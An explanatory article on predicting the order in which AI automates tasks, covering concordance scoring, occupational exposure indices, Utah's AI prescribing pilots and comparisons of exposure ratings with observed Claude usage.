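# Predicting which tasks AI will automate next

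## What an order forecast predicts and how it is scored

Forecasts about automation by artificial intelligence (AI) usually give dates, such as the year in which machines will drive trucks or write software. A smaller body of work tries to predict the order in which AI will become able to do different kinds of work. Economists want these predictions to judge whose work will change soonest, and governments can use them to decide which workers to help first. AI safety researchers can also use them to anticipate dangerous skills, because a harmless skill that reliably appears before a dangerous one gives warning of it.

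These predictions are about individual tasks. The economist David Autor defined a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output", and the research group Epoch AI uses this definition in its review of the field. Examples include moving an object and performing a calculation. An occupation is a set of tasks, and it tends to outlast those tasks. There are still secretaries, for example, although technology has changed most of what they do in a day.

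A task domain is a group of tasks that call on similar skills and materials, such as software engineering, household repair or virology troubleshooting (working out why a laboratory experiment with viruses failed). One occupation can include several domains, and AI may help with only some of them. Epoch AI describes a 2023 experiment in which management consultants used GPT-4, then a leading language model. When they devised new products, they finished 25% faster and the quality of their work rose by more than 40%. But they gave 19% fewer correct answers than consultants without the model when they had to solve a business problem from company data and interviews.

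Two domains are adjacent if they share enough skills, data or tools that progress in one may predict progress in the other. Software engineering is adjacent to hacking because both require the skill of following a long program, whether to repair it or to break into it. Domains can also share training data, which is the text, code and images from which a model learns. A model trained on a lot of medical writing will probably get better at both answering medical exam questions and writing letters to patients. Tools can also link domains, since once a model can operate a web browser, every task that people do in a browser is a little closer to being automated.

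Any claim that two domains are adjacent is a guess until someone checks it against events, because domains that are close together for people may be far apart for a model. For example, an electrician who can explain how to wire a socket can also wire it, but a language model may explain it perfectly and be unable to do it because it has no hands.

### Four events that share a name

People use "automation" to mean at least four different things: a laboratory could build a system that does the task if it made the effort, a model passes a test of the task, people use AI for the task in their work, or AI replaces the person who used to do it.

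Most of the academic literature rates feasibility, the laboratory's ability to build the system. Epoch AI calls this "in-principle-automatability" and complains that ratings of it leave out costs, incentives, how work is rearranged and what society decides. Feasibility is also the hardest of the four to put a date on, because nobody observes it directly. When a company starts selling a working system, outsiders learn only that the system had become feasible by then.

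By late 2026, medical prescribing in Utah had gone through some of these events but not others. State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, but Utah runs a "regulatory sandbox", in which officials waive particular rules for companies testing new technology. Doctronic, a New York startup, applied to let its AI renew prescriptions that a human doctor had already written. The state signed an agreement with the company in October 2025, according to Open Minds' *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, and made it public on 6 January 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) described the programme as the first state-approved one in the US in which an AI could legally take part in renewal decisions.

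Doctronic reported that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time before most of the public had heard of the service. Deseret News (2026) published the figure on the day of the announcement. The figure comes from the company itself and covers treatment plans in general rather than renewals.

Use began at about the same time, in December 2025 according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), or in January according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report. A patient confirms their identity and answers the chatbot's questions about medicines and medical history, and the system looks up the existing prescription in a national pharmacy database. It either sends the renewal to a local pharmacy or passes the patient to one of Doctronic's doctors. The service covers about 190 common drugs and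 leaves out painkillers, injectables and drugs for attention deficit disorder.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes how the pilot is designed to reduce physician review in stages. In each group of medicines, physicians check the first 250 requests before anything goes to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then works alone, calling a clinician when its rules require one. About three months after launch, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that every request still needed a licensed practitioner's authorization. That was still true after seven months, when Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's two chief executives, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that "the AI is still doing all the work". If so, the AI was doing the task but had not replaced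 the doctor.

Even a forecast that AI will be "used" for a task needs to state how much use counts. Fierce Healthcare reports, from the company's data, that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 28% of cases the AI did not recommend renewal, and reviewing physicians thought it was overly cautious in nearly a third of these. Those figures are respectable for a task about to be handed over to AI. But according to figures from local journalists, relayed by Nonalgorithmic, the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests made between January and September, or about a quarter. A forecaster who had written "AI will renew prescriptions by 2026" could claim success based on the recommendations, but would have a harder time doing so based on the completed renewals.

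The wording of the task matters as much as the threshold. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads Utah's medical licensing board, told the Associated Press that patients' circumstances have often changed when they come back after six months. A doctor who renews a prescription may therefore also be doing a small check-up. Doctronic has automated the renewal but, judging by the public evidence, not all of the check-up. Medical researchers cited by Nonalgorithmic found nothing in public materials to show that the system can see laboratory results or a physician's notes.

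In October 2026 a second company, Nolla Health, began a pilot in which AI writes initial prescriptions for acne. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, notes that it covers only mild to moderate cases and topical treatments. The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. For the first 100 patients, two physicians must approve each prescription before it goes out. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews each prescription afterwards. After that, a physician reviews a monthly sample of 10%, along with every case that involves a side effect or an escalation. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) adds that the first two stages last at least four and eight weeks, and that moving on requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval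 from the state. Because of these minimum durations, the AI could not reach the final stage before the last days of December 2026, however good it was. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for twelve months from launch and states that it is a waiver, not an endorsement.

Which of the two kinds of prescribing came first depends on whether they are dated by published test results or by use. Test results put drawing up a treatment plan first, because Doctronic had its 99% result by January 2026 and its results on renewals appeared only in May. In actual use, renewals came first, in the winter of 2025–26. The state barred Doctronic's AI from issuing new prescriptions or changing treatment, so AI in Utah made its first independent choice of drug under Nolla's pilot at the earliest, and for one skin complaint. The order of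 the test results is weak evidence about capability, because the date a company publishes results is a poor guide to when its system acquired an ability. A forecaster working from test scores would still have had to rely on that order.

AI can go from being used to replacing workers much faster in domains that don't require a licence. Epoch AI cites a study of Google's introduction of AI translation in 2016 and 2017, which needed no regulator's approval. For the language pairs that received it, the value of jobs going to online human translators fell by about 30% relative to other pairs. The decline was mainly in routine translation, while freer adaptation of texts for other cultures did not decline over the same period. An order forecast that ranks translation against prescribing therefore can't be scored unless it specifies whether it predicts use or replacement.

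### Order forecasts and date forecasts

An order forecast predicts the order in which AI will become able to do several tasks, whatever the dates. Date forecasts, which predict when AI will become able to do a given task, also imply an order forecast when there are several of them, because we can sort the tasks by date. But we can't work out the dates from a ranking, since its first and second items could be a month or twenty years apart.

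A forecast can be wrong about dates but right about order, or the reverse. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to manage three tasks in 2027, 2029 and 2032, and it manages them in 2022, 2024 and 2027. Every predicted date is five years too late, but the order is correct. Someone who understood what makes one task harder than another but misjudged the general speed of progress would make this kind of forecast. Now suppose another forecaster expects one task in 2025 and a second in 2026, and they arrive in the opposite order. Each date is only a year off, but the order is wrong. When many tasks fall within a short period, small errors in dates are enough to put them in the wrong order.

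The order should be scored separately from the dates because a forecast can be useful for some decisions even when only its order is right. A school choosing which trades to teach could get a good deal of use from such a forecast, but a government preparing for a dangerous ability needs to know whether it has two years or ten.

### Counting pairs

To score an order forecast, take the tasks two at a time. Five tasks make ten pairs; in general, n tasks make n(n − 1)/2. A pair is comparable once AI has done at least one of its tasks. If AI has done both, their dates settle which came first. If AI has done only one, that one came first, whenever the other may follow. A pair in which AI has done neither task stays out of the count, because nobody yet knows the answer. The score is then

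concordance = correctly ordered pairs ÷ comparable pairs.

A perfect ranking scores 1, an exactly reversed one scores 0, and guessing gives 0.5 on average. Statisticians use the same measure in medical studies that end while some patients are still alive. They know that these patients outlived the ones who died, but not which of the survivors will die first.

Take an invented case. A forecaster ranks five tasks, and six years later AI has done three of them.

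| Task | Place in the forecast | Year in which AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing a lecture | 1 | 2 |
| Translating a contract | 2 | 5 |
| Wiring a house | 3 | not yet |
| Filing a tax return | 4 | 4 |
| Cutting hair | 5 | not yet |

Wiring against haircutting cannot be scored, which leaves nine of the ten pairs. The forecaster got two of them wrong by placing translation and wiring before the tax return. Translation should have come after it, and so should wiring, because AI still cannot do wiring in this example. The other seven pairs are right, so the concordance is 7/9, or 0.78.

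A concordance of 7/9 could easily arise by chance here. Of the 60 rankings of these tasks that are distinguishable by this score, ten reach 7/9 or better, so a random ranking would do as well one time in six. A high concordance on a handful of tasks is therefore weak evidence of forecasting skill, and a meaningful test needs a longer list.

A high score across very different domains may also reflect one broad and rather obvious distinction. In this example, six of the nine comparable pairs match a task that AI has done with one it has not, and the first is always desk work and the second manual work. A forecaster who predicts only that AI will automate desk work before manual work, and ranks the tasks within each group as tied, gets all six of these pairs right. By the usual convention a tie earns half a point, so the other three pairs add 1.5, for a total of 7.5 out of 9, or 0.83, which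 is higher than the careful ranking's score. Pairs within a group, such as translation and tax returns, are needed to test whether a forecaster can make finer distinctions.

The score can also change as AI automates more tasks. If AI learns to wire houses before it learns to cut hair, the tenth pair becomes comparable and the forecaster's score rises to 8/10. If AI learns to cut hair first, the score drops to 7/10. Concordance also gives two tasks automated a month apart the same weight as two automated a decade apart, so uncertain dates can matter. Whether Doctronic launched in December or January doesn't affect most comparisons, but it would decide the order of a pair if the other task was automated on New Year's Eve.

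### What a forecast has to beat

An order forecast has two baselines to beat, guessing and extending existing trends, and the second is much harder to beat. To extend the trends, a forecaster plots how well AI has done so far on each task, continues the line, and ranks the tasks by when their lines reach the level that counts as done. Suppose models score 40% on one test and gain ten points a year, and score 70% on another and gain five. If 90% counts as done, the first test needs five more years and the second needs four, so the second test is ranked earlier despite its slower progress. This method requires no expertise. A panel of experts whose ranking does no better has added nothing beyond the existing trends, even if its concordance is well above 0.5.

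The comparison is fair only if the trend uses no data from after the day the experts made their forecast. The method also requires a test with several years of scores, which many kinds of work lack, especially manual trades. Forecasts about those kinds of work can only be compared with guessing or with a crude rule, such as that desk work will be automated first.

Most of the rankings available for scoring come from one of three older methods, which Epoch AI describes in its review. Researchers can rate the features of tasks, as exposure ratings do, by asking for instance how routine a task is or whether a language model could speed it up. They can match tasks to patents, as the economist Michael Webb did in 2019 by extracting verb-noun pairs from AI patents and looking for the same pairs in job descriptions. Or they can ask experts when AI will be able to do the work. Only the surveys give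 dates. The other two methods give each task or occupation a relative score, which can be read as an order forecast only by assuming that what looks more automatable will be automated sooner. Epoch AI also compared several of these scores by occupation and found little agreement. The closest match between any two AI-focused measures left 92% of the variation unexplained, and the other pairs were uncorrelated. Two unrelated rankings agree on only about half of all pairs, and one of them must be wrong wherever they differ, so their average score cannot be much above 0.75.

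## How exposure indices rate tasks

An exposure index scores each occupation by how much of its work AI could affect. The most exact definition of exposure is whether AI could make a task much faster at equal quality. It doesn't measure how many people use AI for the task or how many lose their jobs. Older indices rated other things, such as whether a machine could do a whole job, but researchers build nearly all exposure indices in the same way and from the same data.

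The data come from the US Department of Labor's Occupational Information Network (O*NET) database. Labour market analysts wrote the first entries, and surveys of workers and experts keep them up to date. *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence* (Duckworth, Graham and Osborne, 2019) describes how the database is organised. Each occupation has a list of tasks worded specifically enough to be unique to it. O*NET groups similar tasks from different occupations into "work activities". It also rates the skills, knowledge and abilities that each occupation requires. The edition behind the best-known recent index lists 1,016 occupations, 19,265 tasks and 2,087 work activities.

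To build an index, researchers choose one of these layers, score its items for exposure to AI, and average the scores for each occupation. The choice of layer matters because a single item can cover different kinds of work. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, give the example of "Execute sales or other financial transactions", an activity that includes both a casino cashier cashing cheques in person and an online merchant e-mailing a confirmation. Only the merchant's task can be done entirely on a computer, so a single score for the activity will be wrong for one of them.

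### Expert labels and engineering bottlenecks

In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) rated whole occupations. They and a group of machine learning researchers read the O*NET descriptions of 70 occupations and gave each a 1 if state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They labelled only the occupations they felt most sure about.

To reach the other 632 occupations, they asked what was still holding machines back. They settled on three engineering bottlenecks: perceiving and handling objects, creativity, and social intelligence. Nine O*NET ratings stood in for these, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. A statistical model then learned from the 70 labelled occupations how the nine ratings related to the labels. The model gives each occupation a score f, which can be any number, and converts it into a probability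 of automation:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−f)).

Occupations with a probability above 0.7 counted as high-risk, and they employed 47% of US workers.

Frey and Osborne tested the model a hundred times, each time training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half. It ranked an occupation labelled 1 above an occupation labelled 0 in about 89% of pairs (a concordance of 0.89). Because they scored the predictions against their own labels, the test shows that their judgements followed a pattern in the O*NET ratings, but not whether those judgements were right.

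Labelling whole occupations also inflates the share of jobs rated high-risk, because most jobs include something a machine can't do. Epoch AI reports that when other researchers reworked the method to rate individual tasks, that share fell to 9% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

Duckworth and colleagues, who included Osborne, also rated individual tasks. They asked 156 experts to rate tasks from 1 (not automatable today) to 4 (completely automatable today) and again used a model to extend the ratings, this time to every work activity in O*NET. Cutting fabrics scored 3.93 and routing mail 3.82. The extended ratings are not very reliable, because the model came within half a point of the experts' combined rating for 64.5% of activities, and giving every activity the average rating would have achieved 57.5%. Skills and abilities apparently help only a little in predicting which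 activities experts think a machine can do.

### Overlap with patents

Michael Webb's index scores tasks using patents instead of expert opinion. It compares verb-noun pairs in job descriptions (for example, "diagnose disease") with those in AI patents, and a task scores higher the more often its pairs appear in the patents. According to Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*, Webb got 8,000 pairs from 16,400 patents. He also used other sets of patents to produce separate scores for ordinary software and industrial robots.

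A patent is better evidence of commercial intent than a survey answer, since somebody thought the invention worth protecting. But a patent-based index can only cover inventions already filed, and the patents Webb used predate generative AI. In Webb's index, clinical laboratory technicians and power plant operators ranked near the top and college instructors near the bottom. Having some overlap with patents also means little by itself, because RAND (2023) found that every US occupation already had some exposure to technology patents by 1989.

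### AI applications matched to human abilities

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, Industry, and Geographic Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, started with ten AI applications, including image recognition, translation, language modelling and real-time video games. Crowdworkers judged how closely each application related to each of the 52 human abilities that O*NET uses to describe occupations, such as inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness.

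The arithmetic has two steps. For each ability j, add up its ten relatedness scores to get A(j). Then, for each occupation, take the average of A(j) over all 52 abilities, weighted by how prevalent and how important each ability is in that occupation:

exposure = Σ A(j) × prevalence(j) × importance(j) ÷ Σ prevalence(j) × importance(j).

This formula doesn't include tasks or how fast each application is improving. It gives video games the same weight as language modelling.

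After ChatGPT's release, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023) reweighted their index in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, setting the weight of every application except language modelling to zero. The new scores had a correlation of 0.979 with the old ones. If both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve, the two rankings put about 93% of pairs of occupations in the same order. Yet only four of the original top 20 occupations stayed in the top 20. Telemarketers replaced genetic counsellors in first place, and university teachers took 14 of the 20 places. Two rankings can therefore be nearly identical overall and still disagree about which occupations come first, which is what most users of an order forecast want to know. Webb's index, by contrast, has college instructors among the least exposed.

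Researchers still use the 2021 index, as Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) did in *AI and Jobs* to look for effects of AI on employment. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, used three indices side by side because each rests on different assumptions about what AI can do. One came from Felten's group, one came from Webb, and one was based on a questionnaire about whether work activities suit machine learning.

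### Could a language model halve the time?

Eloundou and colleagues built on the questionnaire approach but asked more specifically whether access to a large language model would cut the time a task takes by at least half, at equal quality. Quality counts as equal if the person receiving the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped. Raters had to imagine a worker of average skill using OpenAI's best model, which could take at most 2,000 words of context and had no information about the past year's events. They then put each task in one of four classes.

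| Class | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E0, no exposure | The model doesn't halve the time, or it lowers the quality | Repairing processing equipment |
| E1, direct exposure | The model alone, in a chat window, halves the time | Translating a text |
| E2, exposure with added software | The model alone isn't enough, but software built on it could halve the time | Summarising a document of more than 2,000 words |
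| E3, exposure with vision | The task needs the model plus a system that can view and create images | Reading text from PDFs |

One of the rubric's worked examples rates prescribing medication, such as antihistamines, as E2, with a note that a human must still make the final decision. Utah's pilots are trying to remove that step.

The raters were the researchers, contractors who had reviewed GPT models' answers for OpenAI, and GPT-4. The humans and GPT-4 agreed 80.8% of the time on whether a task belonged in E1, but both put only about 15% of tasks there, so labels assigned at random in those proportions would agree about 75% of the time. When the researchers slightly reworded the rubric, GPT-4 chose the same class for only 76% of tasks. Many of these errors cancel out when task scores are averaged by occupation, and the human and GPT-4 scores for whole occupations are much closer. The index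 is therefore more reliable for ranking occupations than for ranking single tasks.

### The weight on software that doesn't exist yet

To turn the classes into a score for an occupation, Eloundou and colleagues give each E1 task 1 point, each E0 task 0 points, and each E2 or E3 task a weight d between 0 and 1. The score is the average over the occupation's tasks:

exposure = share of tasks in E1 + d × share of tasks in E2 or E3.

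Eloundou and colleagues report results for d = 0, 0.5 and 1, and usually use 0.5. In most of their calculations, tasks that O*NET marks as core to the occupation count double. They don't account for the hours people spend on each task, so a daily chore can count as much as a yearly one. They acknowledge some odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers, which they attribute to ignoring how important each task is. Weighting tasks by importance instead didn't change the overall findings much.

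The choice of d can decide which of two occupations ranks higher. Suppose 40% of occupation A's tasks are E1, 40% are E2 and 20% are E0, while half of occupation B's tasks are E1 and half are E0. A scores 0.4 + 0.4d, and B scores 0.5 whatever d is. The scores are equal at d = 0.25, so B ranks higher below that value (0.5 to 0.4 at d = 0) and A ranks higher above it (0.6 to 0.5 at d = 0.5).

The same thing happens in the real scores. In the human ratings, interpreters and translators are the most exposed occupation at d = 0, with 76.5% against 75.0% for survey researchers. At d = 0.5, survey researchers lead by 84.4% to 82.4%. The two switch places at a d of about 0.21.

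We have no data on whether d should be above or below 0.5. Eloundou and colleagues chose 0.5 to allow for the extra investment that added software requires, which is a sensible reason for a discount but doesn't determine its size. Using one d for all E2 tasks also treats all missing software as equally far off, whether it is a search tool for law firms, which plenty of companies would pay for, or a system to settle contract disputes, which both sides would have to agree to use. In the later published version of *GPTs are GPTs*, only 1.8% of jobs have more than half their tasks affected by models with simple interfaces, but the figure rises to just over 46% when added software is counted.

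### From a score to a sequence

These indices give no dates and do not measure adoption, and most of their makers do not claim that high-scoring tasks will be automated first. Eloundou and colleagues state that they make no predictions about when people will develop or adopt the technology. Felten and colleagues chose the word "exposure" to stay neutral on whether AI replaces workers or helps them. Duckworth and colleagues asked only about the technology available at the time.

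Frey and Osborne forecast the order in which occupations would be automated. They wrote that their probabilities could be read as "a rough timeline", with the highest-scoring occupations automated relatively soon. They expected a first wave to reach most workers in transport, logistics, office support and factory production, followed by a plateau until engineers overcame the bottlenecks. Events can prove this forecast wrong. A reader has to add several assumptions to get a similar forecast from the other indices.

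The tasks AI speeds up most are often the ones it will soonest do alone, but the link is weaker for whole jobs. When Eloundou and colleagues labelled a sample of tasks themselves, they found that if a model could halve the time a task took, it could usually do the core of the task or nearly all of it. For whole jobs, Felten and colleagues point out that a language model could replace telemarketers or suggest better lines to them during a call, and the exposure score they give the job is the same in both cases. Epoch AI cites a study of customer support agents, who were highly exposed but still talked to the customers themselves. An AI assistant raised their productivity by 14%, mostly by bringing weaker agents up to the level of the best.

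Getting from an average to a date also requires an assumption. If "automated" means that AI can do everything in a job, the date depends on the last task AI becomes able to do, and an average doesn't measure that. An occupation with 20% of its work in E0 may be automated later than one with 50%, if the 20% is surgery and the 50% is stacking shelves. The average is a better guide to how much of a job AI can do than to when AI can do all of it. Even that use requires the job to be roughly the sum of its listed tasks. Eloundou and colleagues accept that most of their analysis fails if it isn't.

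The ratings are also quite coarse, which limits how well they can put tasks in order. At best, the Eloundou classes put E1 tasks first, then those that need more software or vision, then E0. Human raters put about 15% of tasks in the first group, 32% in the second and 53% in the third, so two tasks picked at random will be tied about 40% of the time. Among occupations, 34 have no exposed tasks, including dishwashers and stonemasons, so we can't use the index to predict which of those two AI will replace first. At the other end, 86 occupations get the highest possible score under GPT-4's ratings with d = 1.

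Much of the remaining pattern in the scores is the split between desk work and manual work. Older indices and wages together accounted for 61% to 73% of the variation in Eloundou and colleagues' scores. In the human ratings, the strongest predictors were routine manual work and overlap with robot patents, both associated with lower exposure. After adjusting for differences in scale, each had about three times the effect of any other index.

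A bigger problem is that the scores can go out of date as AI changes. In 2003 Autor and two colleagues classed driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque as non-routine, and so beyond computers. Ten years later Frey and Osborne thought engineers understood both well enough to automate many such tasks. They also gave dishwashing as an example of a job more open to automation than public relations, because it takes so little social intelligence. In the Eloundou ratings a decade later, public relations specialists score 80.6% at d = 0.5 and dishwashers score zero. Some of that reversal arises because Frey and Osborne had robots in mind, while the Eloundou ratings are about language models, which can't do physical work. But technical progress can reorder the Eloundou scores too. If all of occupation A's E2 work consists of summarising long documents, a model that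 can read more than 2,000 words moves that work into E1. A's score at d = 0 then rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and overtakes B's, although neither job has changed.

Predicting the order of use, rather than of capability, requires assuming that people adopt AI soonest where it saves the most time. Eloundou and colleagues expected roughly this, which was one reason they set the threshold as high as 50%. Adoption data can show whether use did follow exposure, but their rating exercise had already turned up difficult cases. Human raters and GPT-4 tended to have trouble rating tasks where many people would have to change their habits, such as meetings, tasks where rules or norms call for a human, such as counselling, and tasks that older technology already does. The rubric rates translating a text E1 but booking a restaurant table E2, because reservation websites exist and it isn't clear what a language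 model would add. A forecast based on these ratings would put translation before restaurant booking, even though computers were booking tables years before ChatGPT.

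## How well exposure indices predicted where AI was used

Exposure indices made before large language models mostly ranked routine and manual work as most open to automation. Later indices put writing, analysis and programming at the top. Enough time has passed to compare both with where AI was used.

### The reversal of the ranking

In *The atomic structure of work*, Gao and Huang (2026) broke work into smaller steps than O*NET does to measure how far the order changed. A plumber's visit to a burst pipe, for example, includes taking down the address, finding the leak and collecting payment. Four open-weight language models (which anyone can download) each drafted a list of steps for every O*NET work activity, read one another's drafts and voted on the best version. Three stronger models settled the contested cases. Gao and Huang dropped 126 activities, mostly because the models still disagreed,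 which left 15,817 steps from 1,961 activities. They then used software to group steps with similar wording, without using any exposure scores, and checked how older and newer indices had rated each group.

| Kind of work | Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Eloundou and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical work with tools | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Monitoring equipment | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Locating and supplying things | 0.63 | 0.39 |
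| Data analysis | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Serving people in person | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Planning and design | 0.29 | 0.50 |

The two columns measure different things, so only the order within each column can be compared. The full comparison has nine groups, and the two indices put only seven of the 36 possible pairs in the same order. Two unrelated rankings would match on about 18. Gao and Huang report the same result as a rank correlation of −0.75, on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical).

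The reversal is much weaker for individual activities. The 2013 scores have a rank correlation of −0.12 with Gao and Huang's 2026 index across 1,958 activities, so the two rankings are close to unrelated. The kinds of work ranked highest and lowest swapped places, and those in between were reshuffled. Language seems to explain much of the swap. Occupations with a larger share of steps that consist of handling language tended to have a lower 2013 probability of automation (a correlation of −0.40 across 618 occupations).

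The reversal is partly a matter of definition, because the 2013 scores took robots into account and the 2023 scores didn't. Gao and Huang acknowledge this but point out that the 2021 index by Felten's group, which predates ChatGPT, already ranked planning above physical work with tools. This only partly answers the objection, because the ten AI applications behind that index were all cognitive, so it left out robotics too.

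Language models became capable of much creative and analytical work before general-purpose robots could handle objects well. Frey and Osborne had expected machines to take on creative work only after a first wave of automation in transport, offices and factories. Their 2013 ranking was still of some use for predicting employment. Gao and Huang cite a 2021 study by Georgieff and Milanez, which found that employment in the occupations with the highest scores grew over the following decade, but more slowly than in those with low scores. Other factors, such as trade, can also slow growth, and the study came out before language models were in wide use. The ranking was less useful for choosing a career, because it gave low scores to the analytical work that newer indices rate as most exposed.

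### Where people used Claude

Eloundou and colleagues published their ratings in early 2023, so the ratings can be compared with AI use that mostly came later. *Labor Market Impacts of AI* (2026), by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, which makes Claude, compares them with data on Claude conversations from four earlier Anthropic reports. It found that 68% of use was for fully exposed tasks, for which a language model alone could halve the time. Another 29% was for partly exposed tasks, which need added software, and 3% was for tasks rated unexposed.

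*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) reports that GPT-4's 2023 ratings put 13.5% of tasks in the fully exposed class and 41.4% in the partly exposed classes, which need added software or vision. That leaves about 45% unexposed. After adjusting for group size, a fully exposed task got about seven times as much use, on average, as a partly exposed one and about 75 times as much as an unexposed one. That is a good result for ratings based on a model that could take in only 2,000 words.

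These figures show how much people used Claude for each kind of task, not when they started. Using them to forecast the order in which tasks will be automated assumes that the most heavily used tasks were also the first. The figures also leave out use of other AI systems. For example, Massenkoff and McCrory report that they had not seen Claude authorize drug refills, a task the 2023 index rated fully exposed. By then, Doctronic's AI was already recommending prescription renewals in Utah.

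The ratings do less well at predicting how much AI each occupation would use. *AI Exposure vs. Realized AI Usage* (Adhikari, 2026) compared seven exposure scores with Claude use in 586 occupations. The rank correlations ran from 0.49 to 0.64. If the scores and usage figures could be converted to bell curves, the scores would put roughly 67% to 73% of pairs of occupations in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. But the ordinary correlations, which also reflect the size of the differences, were only 0.22 to 0.36, so no score explained more than about 13% of the variation in use.

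Most of the mismatch came from a few occupations. Programmers and software developers accounted for over 13% of Claude use, far more than their exposure predicted. Proofreaders, payroll clerks and legal secretaries had high exposure but little use, which Adhikari attributes to rigid office systems and compliance rules. A score built from conversations with Microsoft's Copilot had the lowest rank correlation of the seven, which suggests that even use of one AI product is an imperfect guide to use of another.

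Findings about data entry keyers depend heavily on the choice of usage data. Adhikari counted them among the under-users, but Massenkoff and McCrory put them among the three most exposed occupations, with 67% of their work covered by Claude. Adhikari measured an occupation's share of all use, while Massenkoff and McCrory measured how many of its tasks Claude does. Adhikari also used data from March 2025, which included only the consumer app. Massenkoff and McCrory's later data also include requests that companies' own software sends to Claude automatically, which is how a firm would probably automate data entry.

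The World Bank's *From predictions to practice* is more positive about the indices. It compared predicted exposure with Claude use in one week of November 2025 and found very few occupations with high exposure and low use, or the reverse. Managers were the main exception, with high exposure but relatively low use. The paper suggests that they may worry about confidential decisions or lack time to experiment. Its conclusion is compatible with Adhikari's, because sorting occupations into high and low is easier than predicting how much each will use AI.

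The World Bank also found that Claude use differed between countries in ways a single exposure score can't reflect. In middle-income countries, computing and communications workers accounted for 48% of use and teachers for 24%. In high-income countries, the two groups together accounted for a little over half, and the rest was spread across more professions.

All three comparisons rely on data from Claude, and those data classify conversations by type of task rather than by the user's job. A student who asks Claude to fix a program adds to the total for programming. A Statistics Canada survey avoids both problems by asking workers whether they had used any generative AI in their jobs over the year to March 2026. *How AI is changing the workplace* (Liang, 2026) reports that 65.6% had used it in professional, scientific and technical services, 59.2% in finance and real estate, and 53% in education.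 The figure was 21.1% in transport and warehousing, which Frey and Osborne had placed in their first wave, and 16.3% in hotels and restaurants. This is roughly the order the newer indices would predict. But the figures are for whole industries, and a forecaster who knew only that language models do desk work could have predicted most of that order.

### Agreement built into the measure

Massenkoff and McCrory also created a measure called observed exposure, which is meant to show how much of each occupation's work Claude is actually doing. For each task, they multiply three numbers:

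coverage = used × feasible × automation weight.

"Used" is 1 if the data contain at least 100 work-related instances of the task, and 0 otherwise. "Feasible" is 1 if the 2023 index rated the task fully or partly exposed, and 0 otherwise. The automation weight is 0.5 if people only ever worked on the task together with Claude, and rises towards 1 the more often Claude did the task by itself. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each takes.

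Computer programmers had the highest score, at 75%. About 30% of workers were in occupations that scored zero, including cooks, bartenders and dishwashers. The 2023 ratings implied that language models could help with 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but Claude covered only 33%. Massenkoff and McCrory suggest that legal limits, missing software and the need for human checks explain part of such gaps. The 33% also understates AI use in these jobs, because it excludes other companies' models and rarely recorded tasks, and gives work that people do together with Claude as little as half weight.

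The "feasible" term makes observed exposure a poor test of the 2023 index. If the index rated a task unexposed, the term sets the task's coverage to zero, even if thousands of people use Claude for it. Some of the agreement between the two measures is therefore guaranteed. The 68%, 29% and 3% shares don't have this problem, because Massenkoff and McCrory calculated them without the term. The 3% consists of the uses that the term excludes.

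Mouchel and colleagues provide the figures needed to see how much the filter matters. They took 3,391 tasks, of which 257 had positive coverage, and calculated how often the 2023 index ranked a covered task above an uncovered one. With ties counted as half, this concordance was 0.766. But the index had rated about 49% of the uncovered tasks as unexposed, and because of the filter it was certain to get every pair containing one of them right. For the other 51% its concordance was only 0.543, which is close to guessing:

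0.49 × 1 + 0.51 × 0.543 ≈ 0.77.

Without the filter, the index would still get many of the guaranteed pairs right, since people rarely use Claude for tasks rated unexposed. The filter inflates the total by an unknown amount but doesn't explain why the index did so badly on the other pairs. Among tasks rated at least partly exposed, the index can only distinguish full from partial exposure, and covered tasks were rated fully exposed only about nine percentage points more often than uncovered ones.

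The 2023 ratings were good at predicting where most of the use would go, but poor at predicting which of the less popular tasks people would use Claude for at all. Fully exposed tasks still get seven times as much use, probably because a small number of very popular tasks, many of them in programming, make up most of the total.

### Rating the tasks again in 2026

Ratings made with a 2023 model in mind may be out of date, so Mouchel and colleagues rated the tasks again. They had seven open-weight models sort all 18,796 task-occupation pairs in O*NET into the same four classes that Eloundou and colleagues used. They told the models to assume a 2026 system that can browse the web and work in ordinary office software.

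The researchers tried two further changes, separately and together. First, they gave the models context for each task, which could include news reports, research abstracts and survey data on working conditions, and had them split the task into parts and base their rating on the part that takes up most of the time. Second, they weighted the seven models so that their combined ratings fitted observed Claude use as closely as possible. Because about 92% of tasks had zero coverage, this weighting favoured cautious models, and the most cautious one received half the total weight.

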